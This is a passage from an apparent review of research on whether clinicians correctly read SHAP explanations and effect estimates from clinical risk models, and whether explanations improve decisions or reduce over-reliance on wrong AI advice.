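The clinicians surveyed by Morgan and colleagues made their own estimates, so their answers don't show how well they would read an estimate that software had calculated for one patient. *How do physicians decide to treat* comes closer to that situation, because practising physicians read vignettes that stated the benefits and harms of treatment for life-threatening conditions in wording that doctors commonly use. However, it examined when physicians choose to treat, not whether they understood the figures. A doctor who reads "8 points" might prescribe a drug because she thinks an 8-point reduction is worth the side effects, or because she misreads it to mean that the drug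 will almost certainly work. Neither study tested whether clinicians understand an individualised estimate or its interval.

### Causal information can make familiar decisions worse

A clinician who reads an effect estimate correctly still has to combine it with what she already believes about the treatment. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports online experiments with members of the American public, which suggest that people find this difficult.

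In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised Jane, a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. They could recommend a healthy diet, a 30-minute walk every weekend, less television or avoiding her friends. A third saw only the question, a third also read a text about what affects body weight, and a third also saw the same information in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Of those who saw only the question, 88.8% chose the healthy diet, which was the correct answer. This fell to 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram.

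More people chose the weekend walk when they had the causal information (14.5%, versus 9.1% without it). Exercise affects weight and was included in the diagram, but one short walk a week is less than the diagram recommended. Some participants may have recognised a true cause and overlooked how little of it the option offered. A doctor could similarly recognise that a drug works and overlook that its effect is very small.

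The second experiment was about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and wants to avoid insulin injections. The correct answer, out of four suggestions, was to order a chicken salad and go for a bike ride with his friends. Among people without diabetes, a causal diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among people with type 2 diabetes, the share fell from 61.5% to 50.0%, but there were only 23 of them and the fall was not statistically significant.

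A third experiment repeated both questions and found the same pattern, but it again included too few people with diabetes to analyse. Participants also reported how confident they were. The diagram reduced the share who felt very confident about the weight question from 82.6% to 69.5%. For the diabetes question, it raised that share from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without the disease.

The fourth experiment showed that participants could understand causal information when they had no beliefs of their own to combine it with. About 80% correctly answered questions about invented machines, robots and aliens. On a question about reducing the risk of a retirement fund, causal information lowered the share of correct answers from 70.3% to 58.0%. On a new diabetes question, it made no overall difference for people without the disease. Of the 19 participants with type 2 diabetes, all those not given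 causal information answered correctly, compared with 41.7% of those given it. The difference was statistically significant, but the group is far too small to support a firm conclusion.

Zheng and colleagues think the diagrams lowered experienced people's accuracy because people struggle to fit new information into beliefs they already hold. The researchers also considered whether experienced people ignored the diagrams. This seems unlikely, because they spent as long on the questions as everyone else, and ignoring the diagrams would have left their accuracy unchanged.

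Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, tested this idea by asking 337 people to explain their answers to similar questions. People again did best without causal information, getting 61.6% correct, compared with 53.5% when given a text and 50.1% when given a diagram. Their explanations often went beyond the information they had been given. One person wrote, "I feel that we're overmedicating people, so I just went with good old exercise".

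Prior knowledge and personal experience were associated with correct answers when people had no causal information, but not when they had a diagram. When the information came as text, people did worse if it partly matched their beliefs. Those whose beliefs it contradicted did better, perhaps because they could treat it as something new. Clinicians would often find that an estimate partly matches their beliefs. For example, a doctor who already believes that a drug helps people with diabetes might see an estimate that agrees but shows a much smaller benefit than she expected.

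Clinicians would not necessarily do as badly as these participants. The people with diabetes had experience of the disease but did not necessarily know more about it, and in the fourth experiment they scored slightly lower on a knowledge test. Doctors have both experience and tested knowledge. An effect estimate may also be easier to use than the diagrams, because it gives the size of one treatment's effect on one outcome, while the diagrams showed general causes such as diet and exercise. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw only the causal paths relevant to the decision, and worse ones when they saw extra paths.

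### When an explanation of a model changes beliefs about the world

Readers may also take an explanation of a model as information about what a treatment would do. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this with counterfactual explanations in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. For the patient with high blood pressure who was prescribed insulin, such an explanation might be, "If she had not been prescribed insulin, the model would have predicted a 16% risk instead of 40%." This is true of the model, but a reader could take it as a reason to stop the insulin.

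The experiments were about salaries instead of health. In the first, 93 members of the public advised a friend called Tom, who wanted to earn more. One group just considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. A second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group received the prediction with a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

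Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to have higher salaries, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations did not change what participants expected, but they made them significantly more willing to recommend the factors. Participants became readier to treat an office plant as a cause of a high salary, even though they did not think it was a better sign of one. The explanations made no significant difference for the degree or for working in a particular sector, which most people already believed could raise a salary.

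In the second experiment, half of the 271 participants also read a note. For those who saw explanations, it said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. The note lowered their recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. This is encouraging for hospitals, because a warning against one specific misreading is easy to add to a chart. But participants saw the note on its own page and again before the questions, whereas a doctor who sees the same warning fifty times a week may stop reading it.

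The note may also have removed only part of the effect. In this larger experiment, people who saw a prediction without any explanation were more willing to recommend the factors than people who had never heard of the AI system. Just learning that a model uses a feature may therefore make the feature look a little more like a cause.

Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for less familiar topics, because the explanations had the clearest influence on factors that participants thought were only weakly related to salary. If so, clinicians would be fairly unlikely to misread the role of insulin, whose purpose they know, and more likely to misread that of an unfamiliar laboratory marker. This remains a prediction, because the experiments included neither clinicians nor SHAP values. People might also be less inclined to read a SHAP bar causally, because it is less explicit than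 a sentence that begins with "if".

Tests of whether people understand a model would not detect this error. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, for instance, participants studied a series of explained decisions and then predicted what the AI system would decide in new cases. Someone taking a test like this could predict every decision about Tom's salary correctly and still make the error of advising him to buy the plant.

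### Comparing SHAP values and effect estimates directly

None of these experiments tested how well the same clinical staff understood both a SHAP chart and an effect estimate. Comparing scores across studies can't reliably show which is easier to understand, because the people, the diseases and the difficulty of the questions differed. In the QCancer experiment, 24% of medical students chose the right description of a SHAP value, while 40% of the clinicians in the eight-country survey judged a risk difference correctly. Both questions had four possible answers, but the students had to identify what a number meant, while the clinicians had to judge how large an effect was.

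A fair comparison would randomly assign clinicians to see the same patients with either SHAP charts or effect estimates. Both groups would answer the same questions about why the score is high, how it would change if an entry changed, and what a treatment would do. For each group, the right answer to some questions would be "impossible to tell". For example, an effect estimate for a blood pressure drug cannot show why Mrs Ellis's score is 30%.

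The researchers should also check whether clinicians read one format as they would the other. The best-understood way to present a treatment effect puts two risks side by side, and Mrs Ellis's waterfall plot also has two risks, the 12% baseline and her own 30%. A clinician used to reading "without treatment" and "with treatment" could take the 12% for the risk she would have if doctors treated everything on the chart. A third group should therefore see both kinds of number on one screen, to test whether they read Mrs Ellis's SHAP value of +6 for high blood pressure as meaning that the drug would lower her risk by 6 points.

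## Whether explanations improve clinical decisions

A risk score or a treatment recommendation often changes what clinicians decide. In most experiments, adding an explanation made little further difference, and none clearly showed that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. Much of the work on clinical scores dates from 2018 to 2023, but it still matters because newer studies have mostly been small or used images.

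### Separating the explanation from the advice

To measure an explanation's effect, researchers have to compare clinicians who see advice alone with clinicians who see the same advice and an explanation. If they compare explained advice with no advice, they may attribute the effect of the advice to the explanation.

In a 2018 study, anaesthetists were better at predicting when a patient's blood oxygen would fall during surgery if they used Prescience, a system that gives a risk score and shows which features raised the risk. But they received the score and the explanation together, so the score could account for the whole improvement. *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment* (2018) has the same limitation. Physicians assessed eight to ten patients' risks from surgery, then assessed them again after seeing the model's scores along with the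 top features behind them.

Some of the advice must also be wrong, to test whether an explanation helps clinicians notice errors. Suppose a model advises clinicians to admit or discharge 100 invented patients and is right about 90 of them. Without an explanation, clinicians follow the advice 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. One kind of explanation makes them follow both right and wrong advice more often, while another also helps them notice errors.

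| | Advice alone | Explanation that only persuades | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 90) | 72 | 81 | 81 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 10) | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 74 | 82 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by 8 points, even though it slightly increases over-reliance. Researchers who used only the 90 correct recommendations in an experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

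Researchers also need a trustworthy standard for what counts as wrong, which can be hard to set for treatments. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a clinician's insulin dose counted as agreeing with an expert panel's if it changed in the same direction and differed by no more than 20%. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used six simulated cases with safe or unsafe AI recommendations. Other doctors tested the cases beforehand and agreed with the safety ratings 93% of the time.

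Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define over-reliance and under-reliance for numerical estimates. A clinician over-relies on a model if she moves towards its estimate when her own was closer to the truth, and under-relies on it if she ignores a better estimate. In their design, clinicians work first unaided, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation.

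### General practitioners and cancer risk

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) gave 157 general practitioners in the UK 20 vignettes of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The doctors estimated each patient's risk and said how inclined they were to refer. They then saw the patient's QCancer score, without being told which algorithm produced it, and could revise their answers. Their inclination to refer changed 26% of the time, but they switched their decision only 3% of the time. The changes brought their decisions closer to clinical guidelines.

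The doctors had not simply ignored the score. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, used data from the same experiment to measure how far the doctors' estimates moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate)

A doctor who first estimates a risk of 10%, sees a score of 20% and settles on 15% has given the score a weight of 0.5. On average, the doctors gave the score and their own judgement equal weight. People in most earlier experiments, often students doing less important tasks, stayed closer to their first estimates. But 10% and 15% are both above the 3% referral threshold, so even a large change in a doctor's estimate may not change her decision.

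These doctors did not see which features produced each score. In the follow-up experiment, published in 2023, Pálfi and co-authors added a chart of the features' relative weights, based on the model's regression coefficients. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* reports that the chart increased neither the doctors' trust in QCancer nor their use of its advice.

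The researchers suspected that the doctors found the chart hard to understand, which is plausible given the medical students' poor results in the later comprehension test. The doctors may also have learned little from the chart, because vignettes of this kind contain few details that QCancer doesn't use. A doctor who has just read about a patient's symptoms doesn't need a chart to find them. The same chart might be more useful with a real record that has hundreds of entries.

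Greater use of the advice would not by itself have shown that the chart worked. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues found in 2022 that a clinical system's advice influenced healthcare providers more when the system explained it, but more influence improves decisions only if the advice is better than the provider's own judgement.

### Choosing doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested treatment advice on 86 intensive-care doctors. For each of 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

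In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's details. In others they also saw the doses other doctors chose, the doses an AI system recommended, or the AI doses with a simple explanation of which features mattered most. The researchers measured how much the doctors' doses differed, in either direction, from the average dose unaided doctors chose for the same patient.

| Extra information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
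|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant for the AI recommendations, with or without an explanation, but not for other doctors' doses. Adding the explanation did not increase the AI's influence or slow the doctors down. They rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and several said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. As the insulin example showed, the plausibility of a feature does not reliably show whether a model is good or misleading, so this reaction is weak evidence about whether the recommended doses were right.

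Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues therefore question whether self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations. This is a problem for the many studies that rely on ratings.

The experiment measured influence on the doctors' doses but not the quality of those doses, because experts do not agree on the correct doses for such patients. Doctors saw the AI's recommended dose and an explanation listing the features behind it, but no estimate of how much that dose would change the patient's chance of survival. Such an estimate would have been more relevant to their choice, but the experiment did not test whether it would have led to different doses.

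*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a newer experiment with simulated patients (2025), included dangerous recommendations. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. There was no significant relationship between how far a doctor's first choice was from the average dose and how likely the doctor was to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital can't count on unusual prescribing to identify the doctors most at risk of over-reliance.

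Explanations may not protect these doctors from poor recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier study of psychiatric medication in which clinicians were misled by intentionally poor recommendations even when these came with explanations.

### Admitting cancer patients with Covid-19

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* tested SHAP values on CORONET, a clinical risk score from 0 to 3 that estimates how severe Covid-19 will be in a patient with cancer. CORONET recommends hospital admission for scores above 1 and discharge for scores below 1.

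Eighteen doctors, four nurses and a pharmacist decided whether to admit ten fictitious patients. For the first five, they saw only CORONET's score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a bar chart of SHAP values and a plot comparing the patient with patients in the training data. When the recommendation was right, the clinicians made the correct decision almost 90% of the time.

The researchers included one patient in each set for whom CORONET would wrongly recommend discharge. Daniel needed admission because of kidney problems caused by the rapid breakdown of his cancer after chemotherapy, and Christine because of her recent chemotherapy. CORONET's recommendations were based only on the severity of Covid-19, so neither reason affected them.

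| Patient | What the professionals saw | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Score alone | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Christine | Score with explanation | 11 of 23 (48%) |

This comparison can't show whether the explanation reduced over-reliance. Daniel and Christine had different medical problems, and everyone saw Daniel first, so Christine's case may have been easier or the professionals may have become more careful. The difference of four people out of 23 could also easily be due to chance.

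The experiment does show a limit of SHAP charts. Christine's chart divided her score among the features that CORONET used, so no bar could represent a danger outside those features. A professional had to notice what was missing to catch the mistake. A sentence such as "This score does not account for complications of chemotherapy" might have helped more than accurate SHAP values.

Decision times suggest that the explanation affected people differently depending on whether they agreed with the model. Those who followed the recommendation took a median of 48 seconds with the score alone and 38 with the explanation (p = 0.04). Those who went against it took 61 seconds with the score alone and 84 with the explanation, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.17).

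The researchers suggest that explanations may reassure people who already agree and make others think harder. Practice could also explain the faster agreement, because the explained cases always came second. Some participants may have rushed too, since nine finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes.

Before the experiment, 20 of the 23 professionals said they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, but the explanation did not significantly change their trust or satisfaction. Thirteen reported no change in their understanding of why CORONET made wrong recommendations, and four felt they understood this less well. Half found the version with the explanation more helpful for cases where they were unsure, but this improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

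### The UK regulator's working group

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, brought together regulators, healthcare professionals and data scientists to discuss predictions that come with explanations. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's workshops and a pilot study whose results the group discussed.

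Eight outside clinicians judged whether each of ten synthetic patients was at high or low risk of a heart attack. They then saw a neural network's prediction, its confidence and an explanation from LIME. LIME scores each feature by slightly altering the patient's features many times and fitting a simple model to the network's resulting predictions.

| Patients | Network correct | Majority of clinicians correct before seeing it |
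|---|---|---|
| Five at high risk | 4 | 5 |
| Five at low risk | 4 | 1 |

The network's diagnosis differed from the majority's for six patients and was correct for four of them. After seeing the network's output, the clinicians changed their diagnosis to match it in five of the six cases, and their overall accuracy improved. All the clinicians said the explanations had increased their confidence.

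However, at least one of those five changes must have been for the worse, since the network was right in only four of the disputed cases. Alattal and colleagues report that the clinicians had correctly identified a patient as high risk, then switched to the network's wrong diagnosis. Missing a likely heart attack is usually worse than a false alarm. The regulators in the group saw the switch as a sign of automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.

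Alattal and colleagues report that the explanations improved trust and accuracy, but the pilot had no group that saw the predictions alone. Someone who copied the network's predictions without looking at the explanations would have got eight of the ten patients right, while the majority of clinicians, unaided, got six right. The network's stated confidence may also have influenced the clinicians, although it was not always reliable. In the two examples shown at the workshops, it was 97% for both the correct prediction and the wrong one.

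The working group recommended simple models where they perform well enough, thorough validation, and training to help clinicians judge when to reject a model's advice. It did not conclude that hospitals should avoid explanations, but it warned that clinicians might not have time to interpret LIME charts, which the data scientists had found simple.

### Evidence from X-rays, ultrasound and skin images

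Studies of medical images also provide evidence on wrong advice and differences among clinicians. They did not test SHAP values on risk scores, so they offer only indirect support for the findings above.

In a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, using chest X-rays and other clinical information. Unaided, they were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas the model had used. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises the results.

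The researchers also built deliberately biased models. One predicted pneumonia if a patient was 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density instead of the lungs. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps did not help them regain it. A SHAP chart might make such a bias even harder to spot. Older people do get pneumonia more often, so a long bar for age would look reasonable, whereas a heatmap over the bones looks out of place in a diagnosis of pneumonia.

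In the three-stage experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and a doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days with the model's prediction. Adding an explanation, which showed similar parts of earlier images, reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this reduction was not significant (p = 0.6).

The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. One participant agreed with the model for 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit. Unlike in the intensive-care experiment, those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more. The study had only ten participants, so this is weak evidence that clinicians know when an explanation is helping them.

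A dermatology study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared clinicians with the public. Nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with help from an AI tool and explanations written by a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that these explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

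Doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but the explanations didn't clearly help them. According to Digital Health Insights, clinicians improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not significant. Medical students followed wrong advice more readily than experienced doctors did, so experiments on students may overstate the risk that experienced doctors will follow it.

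Experience protected doctors less when the advice came first. Columbia DBMI reports that doctors deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when it came with an explanation. A hospital could ask clinicians to record a judgement before the software shows its score, though this takes time and would not suit every alert.

### Should validation come before explanation?

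*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that hospitals should not rely on explanations to make individual predictions safe. Current methods can give a broad idea of how a model works, but their explanations of single decisions are often unreliable or superficial. Even when an explanation is accurate, the clinician must still decide whether the prediction has a sound basis, and people tend to find reasons that fit what they already believe.

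They would put rigorous validation first because, as Nicolson and colleagues note, they see it as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Researchers test the model on patients who were not in its training data, including patients from other hospitals, and measure how often it is wrong and for whom. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

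The experiments give this argument considerable support. Even with the heatmaps, clinicians were misled by a model that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. A validation study that reported results by age could have revealed the false alarms before anyone used the model.

In the regulator's pilot, the neural network's AUROC on the synthetic data was 0.80, compared with 0.90 for a logistic regression and 0.96 for a random forest. The researchers chose the network to test explanations of a complex model, but a hospital with the same three options could probably prevent more errors by switching to the random forest than by explaining the network.

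The main reply is that validation measures a model's accuracy across a group, but a clinician has to decide about one patient. If a model is right about 95 patients in 100, a doctor can't learn from its validation report whether Mrs Ellis is one of the other five. Validation also wouldn't detect an error in her record, such as another patient's insulin prescription, which a doctor might notice on her SHAP chart.

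The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's account. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that explanations can prompt safety checks.

Clinicians do need a way to spot errors in individual cases, but it does not follow that SHAP charts provide one. In the experiments where the advice was known to be wrong, the models mostly failed because they had learned a bias or left out something important. An incorrect entry in the record is a better test for SHAP, because the chart can draw attention to it. But a plain list of the patient's features might do this just as well, without numbers that a clinician could misread.

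Researchers could test this by planting such errors in some patients' records and randomly assigning clinicians to see the score alone, the score with a list of features, or the score with a SHAP chart. They would count how many planted errors each group caught and how often each group rejected a correct score. If the SHAP group caught more errors than the list group without rejecting more correct scores, hospitals would have a good reason to show the chart even for a well-validated model.

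## What clinicians say about SHAP explanations

Clinicians who compare SHAP charts with other explanations usually prefer SHAP, mainly because the charts are quick to read. In interviews, they also describe what confuses them and what they would use a chart for, which ratings alone don't capture. But in the interviews and rating studies below, clinicians judged their own understanding, and the researchers did not check whether those judgments were correct.

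### Heart specialists and a bar chart

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns doctors when a patient with chronic heart failure is likely to suddenly get worse. Its model estimates the risk from seven blood values, including haemoglobin, sodium and NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain. Eight of the 15 participants had no experience of AI at work.

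Every participant saw the same patient's prediction with three explanations. A SHAP bar chart showed how much each blood value contributed. A table of counterfactuals listed three sets of altered blood values that would have lowered the predicted risk. The third explanation was a rule from a method called Anchors, which gave thresholds for two blood values and put the risk between 67% and 100%. The interviewers briefly explained how to read each explanation before asking about it.

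The table shows how many of the 15 participants ranked each explanation first or made each kind of comment at least once.

| | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked it first | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Said it helped them understand the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Said it matched their own view | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Misunderstood it or found its meaning unclear | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Said it told them about the prediction's accuracy | 9 | 8 | 4 |

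Participants liked SHAP's colours and bars, which gave them a quick overview. But SHAP also confused more participants than any other explanation. Several did not understand the axis labels or units, and a cardiologist with 25 years' experience said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is."

The researchers report that a brief explanation resolved this confusion. If so, a hospital could prevent some of it with a short introduction and clearer labels. Few participants asked for details about SHAP values, which the researchers take as a sign that clinicians don't always need extensive technical training. The bars may also have looked so familiar that participants saw no reason to ask.

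The comments about accuracy suggest that some confusion remained. A SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy, because its values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline whether the prediction is right or wrong. Some of the nine participants may have meant that a cardiologist can compare the chart with her own assessment and become more or less confident in the prediction, but anyone who treats the chart itself as evidence that the prediction is accurate has misread it.

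Participants also suggested adding normal ranges to the chart. These would help a doctor judge the patient's blood values, but the doctor could then think that each bar measures how far a value is from normal. A SHAP bar instead depends on the baseline. If most of the background patients have poor kidney function, a patient's slightly abnormal kidney values could get a bar showing that they lower her predicted risk.

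Some participants treated the explanations as guides to treatment. One cardiologist would have used the SHAP chart when choosing medication doses and would also have looked for anaemia or iron deficiency. Investigating a low haemoglobin value is good practice with or without a chart, but SHAP values provide no basis for choosing a dose.

Participants disagreed more clearly about the counterfactual table. One cardiologist thought it showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue" to lower the patient's risk. Another warned that it might lead someone to mistakenly give a blood transfusion to raise haemoglobin. The internist pointed out that doctors cannot influence NT-proBNP directly. Six participants also misread the table's three rows as measurements taken over time. Medical training evidently helps some clinicians, but not all, notice that a change in a model's input is not a treatment.

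One of the interviewers had helped develop the prototype, which may have made participants more polite about it. Each participant also saw only one example of each explanation, and two senior cardiologists had checked that the examples were clinically plausible. Participants might have been less positive about a chart with an odd feature at the top.

### The same kind of chart with unfamiliar features

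Another SHAP chart was much less useful to 13 clinicians who work with lung cancer patients in Austria, Italy and Germany. Researchers interviewed them about a planned tool to detect early cachexia, a dangerous wasting of muscle and fat, from scans. The chart explained an imaginary patient's result with measurements of fat, muscles and organs, including a hip muscle and the pancreas.

Seven of the clinicians said they were familiar with these features and five said they were partly familiar, but when the interviewers asked further questions, many turned out to know little more than the names. Ten of the 13 said they could not use the chart to judge whether the tool's result was valid. Only two said they could. Both were nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans but do not usually treat the patients, so the doctors who would have to explain a warning to a patient could not assess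 the reasons for it.

The contrast with the heart failure interviews suggests that the cardiologists found their chart easy partly because they were familiar with the blood values. A doctor who checks NT-proBNP every day can follow a chart with NT-proBNP at the top without knowing what the bar's length measures. She would have less knowledge to rely on if the top feature were the size of a hip muscle.

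In the cachexia interviews, the researchers also suspected that some clinicians had overstated their familiarity because they felt they were being tested. Clinicians may likewise overstate their understanding when an interviewer asks whether a chart is clear, so a "yes" is weak evidence that they understand it.

Some clinicians distrust SHAP because it looks so easy. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed eleven clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, surgery and radiology. The researchers used a simple invented example to explain SHAP, counterfactuals and a model made of weighted rules. Most participants preferred SHAP, though some said they already knew this kind of explanation and might be biased towards it. One thought that even a non-professional could understand the chart, but another asked, "is it really then that simple?"

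That doubt is justified when a model's features interact, because a SHAP chart does not show the interactions. Röber and colleagues warn that such a chart can give readers a false sense of understanding, and that people often wrongly take explanations to imply causes. One of their participants raised the question of cause about counterfactuals, but the same caution applies to SHAP.

### Emergency doctors and infectious disease specialists

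The best explanation for one specialty may not suit another. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, reviewed predictions of whether patients with Covid-19 needed to be admitted. Each doctor watched a training video on how to read the explanations, then reviewed ten real cases.

The clinicians saw SHAP values and a decision tree from AraucanaXAI, a method that fits a small tree to cases similar to the patient's. They also saw a Bayesian network, a separate prediction model that represents how the features and the outcome depend on each other. They rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how intuitively understandable it was and how much it helped them make a proper decision.

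SHAP got the highest ratings on both questions and the Bayesian network got the lowest. After each case, the clinicians chose the explanation that suited it best. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of their reviews, while the emergency doctors chose SHAP in 44% and AraucanaXAI in 36%. Clinicians with at least ten years' experience chose SHAP in 48% and AraucanaXAI in 44%.

Two of the clinicians thought aloud as they worked. The emergency doctor liked AraucanaXAI because its trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Both clinicians spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree. Seventeen seconds is enough to find the longest bars, but leaves little time to check the baseline and the units. Clinicians value SHAP for its speed, but they may be fast partly because they skip these checks.

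### How much a rating can tell

The Pavia study also shows that ratings from a small panel can establish little. The researchers had two clinicians, one from each specialty, rate each case independently. They measured agreement within each pair using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. None of the five pairs reached 0.4, the researchers' threshold for moderate agreement, for any of the explanations. A high rating from one doctor therefore did not reliably predict another doctor's rating of the same chart.

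An average rating can hide disagreement among clinicians. Five clinicians who all rate a chart 4 out of 6 produce the same average as five who rate it 6, 6, 5, 2 and 1, but two clinicians in the second group find the chart hard to understand. In a panel of five, one person who changes a rating from 3 to 6 raises the average by 0.6 points.

Repeated ratings by the same people don't fully solve this problem. The researchers report that the two specialties differed in how understandable they found the Bayesian network (p < 0.001). The test they describe cannot give a p-value that low when it compares five people with five others, so they must have counted each case review separately. But ten reviews by one doctor who dislikes network diagrams are not ten independent opinions, so the difference is less certain than the p-value suggests.

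The two ratings also tended to rise and fall together. This may be because clear explanations helped clinicians decide what to do, or equally because clinicians formed one overall impression of each explanation and used it to answer both questions.

Finally, clinicians gave high ratings but still accepted most of the wrong predictions. They agreed with the model in 86% of reviews, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Some of these cases were probably borderline, because "wrong" meant that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done. The study also had no group without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the high agreement.

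### When two methods give different reasons

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, as the two versions of SHAP did when features were correlated. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they thought of such disagreements. The clinicians discussed a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will set off the hospital's early warning system.

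The researchers showed participants alerts for two patients, along with the three main factors behind each alert according to two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alert, while the second method's list did not include it. For the other patient, both methods listed the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

Participants were not very concerned about these differences as long as the alert was correct. A senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 participants indicated they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor, because the staff would still have to find out what was wrong with the patient.

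This attitude is reasonable when an alert is only a prompt to examine a patient. Staff should go to the bedside whichever vital sign tops the list, and they will learn more there than from either explanation. Both lists may also be valid, because heart rate, breathing and blood pressure often change together in a patient who is getting worse, and two methods can divide the credit among them differently.

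An explanation carries more risk when it affects what a clinician does next. Suppose one method puts insulin at the top of Mrs Ellis's chart and another puts high blood pressure there. Her doctor would refer her to a kidney specialist either way. But a doctor who used the top bar to choose a treatment might stop her insulin after seeing the first chart and treat her blood pressure after seeing the second.

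Explanations are also less useful for detecting false alarms when clinicians tolerate conflicting reasons. The researchers used only correct alerts so that participants would not reject a good prediction because of an imperfect explanation. Staff on a real ward don't know in advance which alerts are correct. If they would respond the same way to any plausible list of factors, the list cannot help them decide whether to believe the alert.

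Clinicians who see two lists may also choose the one they already agree with. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method's explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". The researchers, however, think that disagreements encouraged participants to examine the output critically. Both could happen, but interviews about two patients are not enough to show which is more common during a busy shift.

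Participants thought junior staff would benefit most from explanations because they are still learning to interpret a patient's condition. But junior staff may also find it harder to recognise a misleading explanation.

### Agreement with what clinicians already believe

Clinicians often judge an explanation by whether it matches their own reasoning. Twelve of the 14 participants in the Australian interviews said a match increased their trust. In the heart failure interviews, one cardiologist was reassured to see NT-proBNP at the top of the SHAP chart because the cardiologist would have guessed the same.

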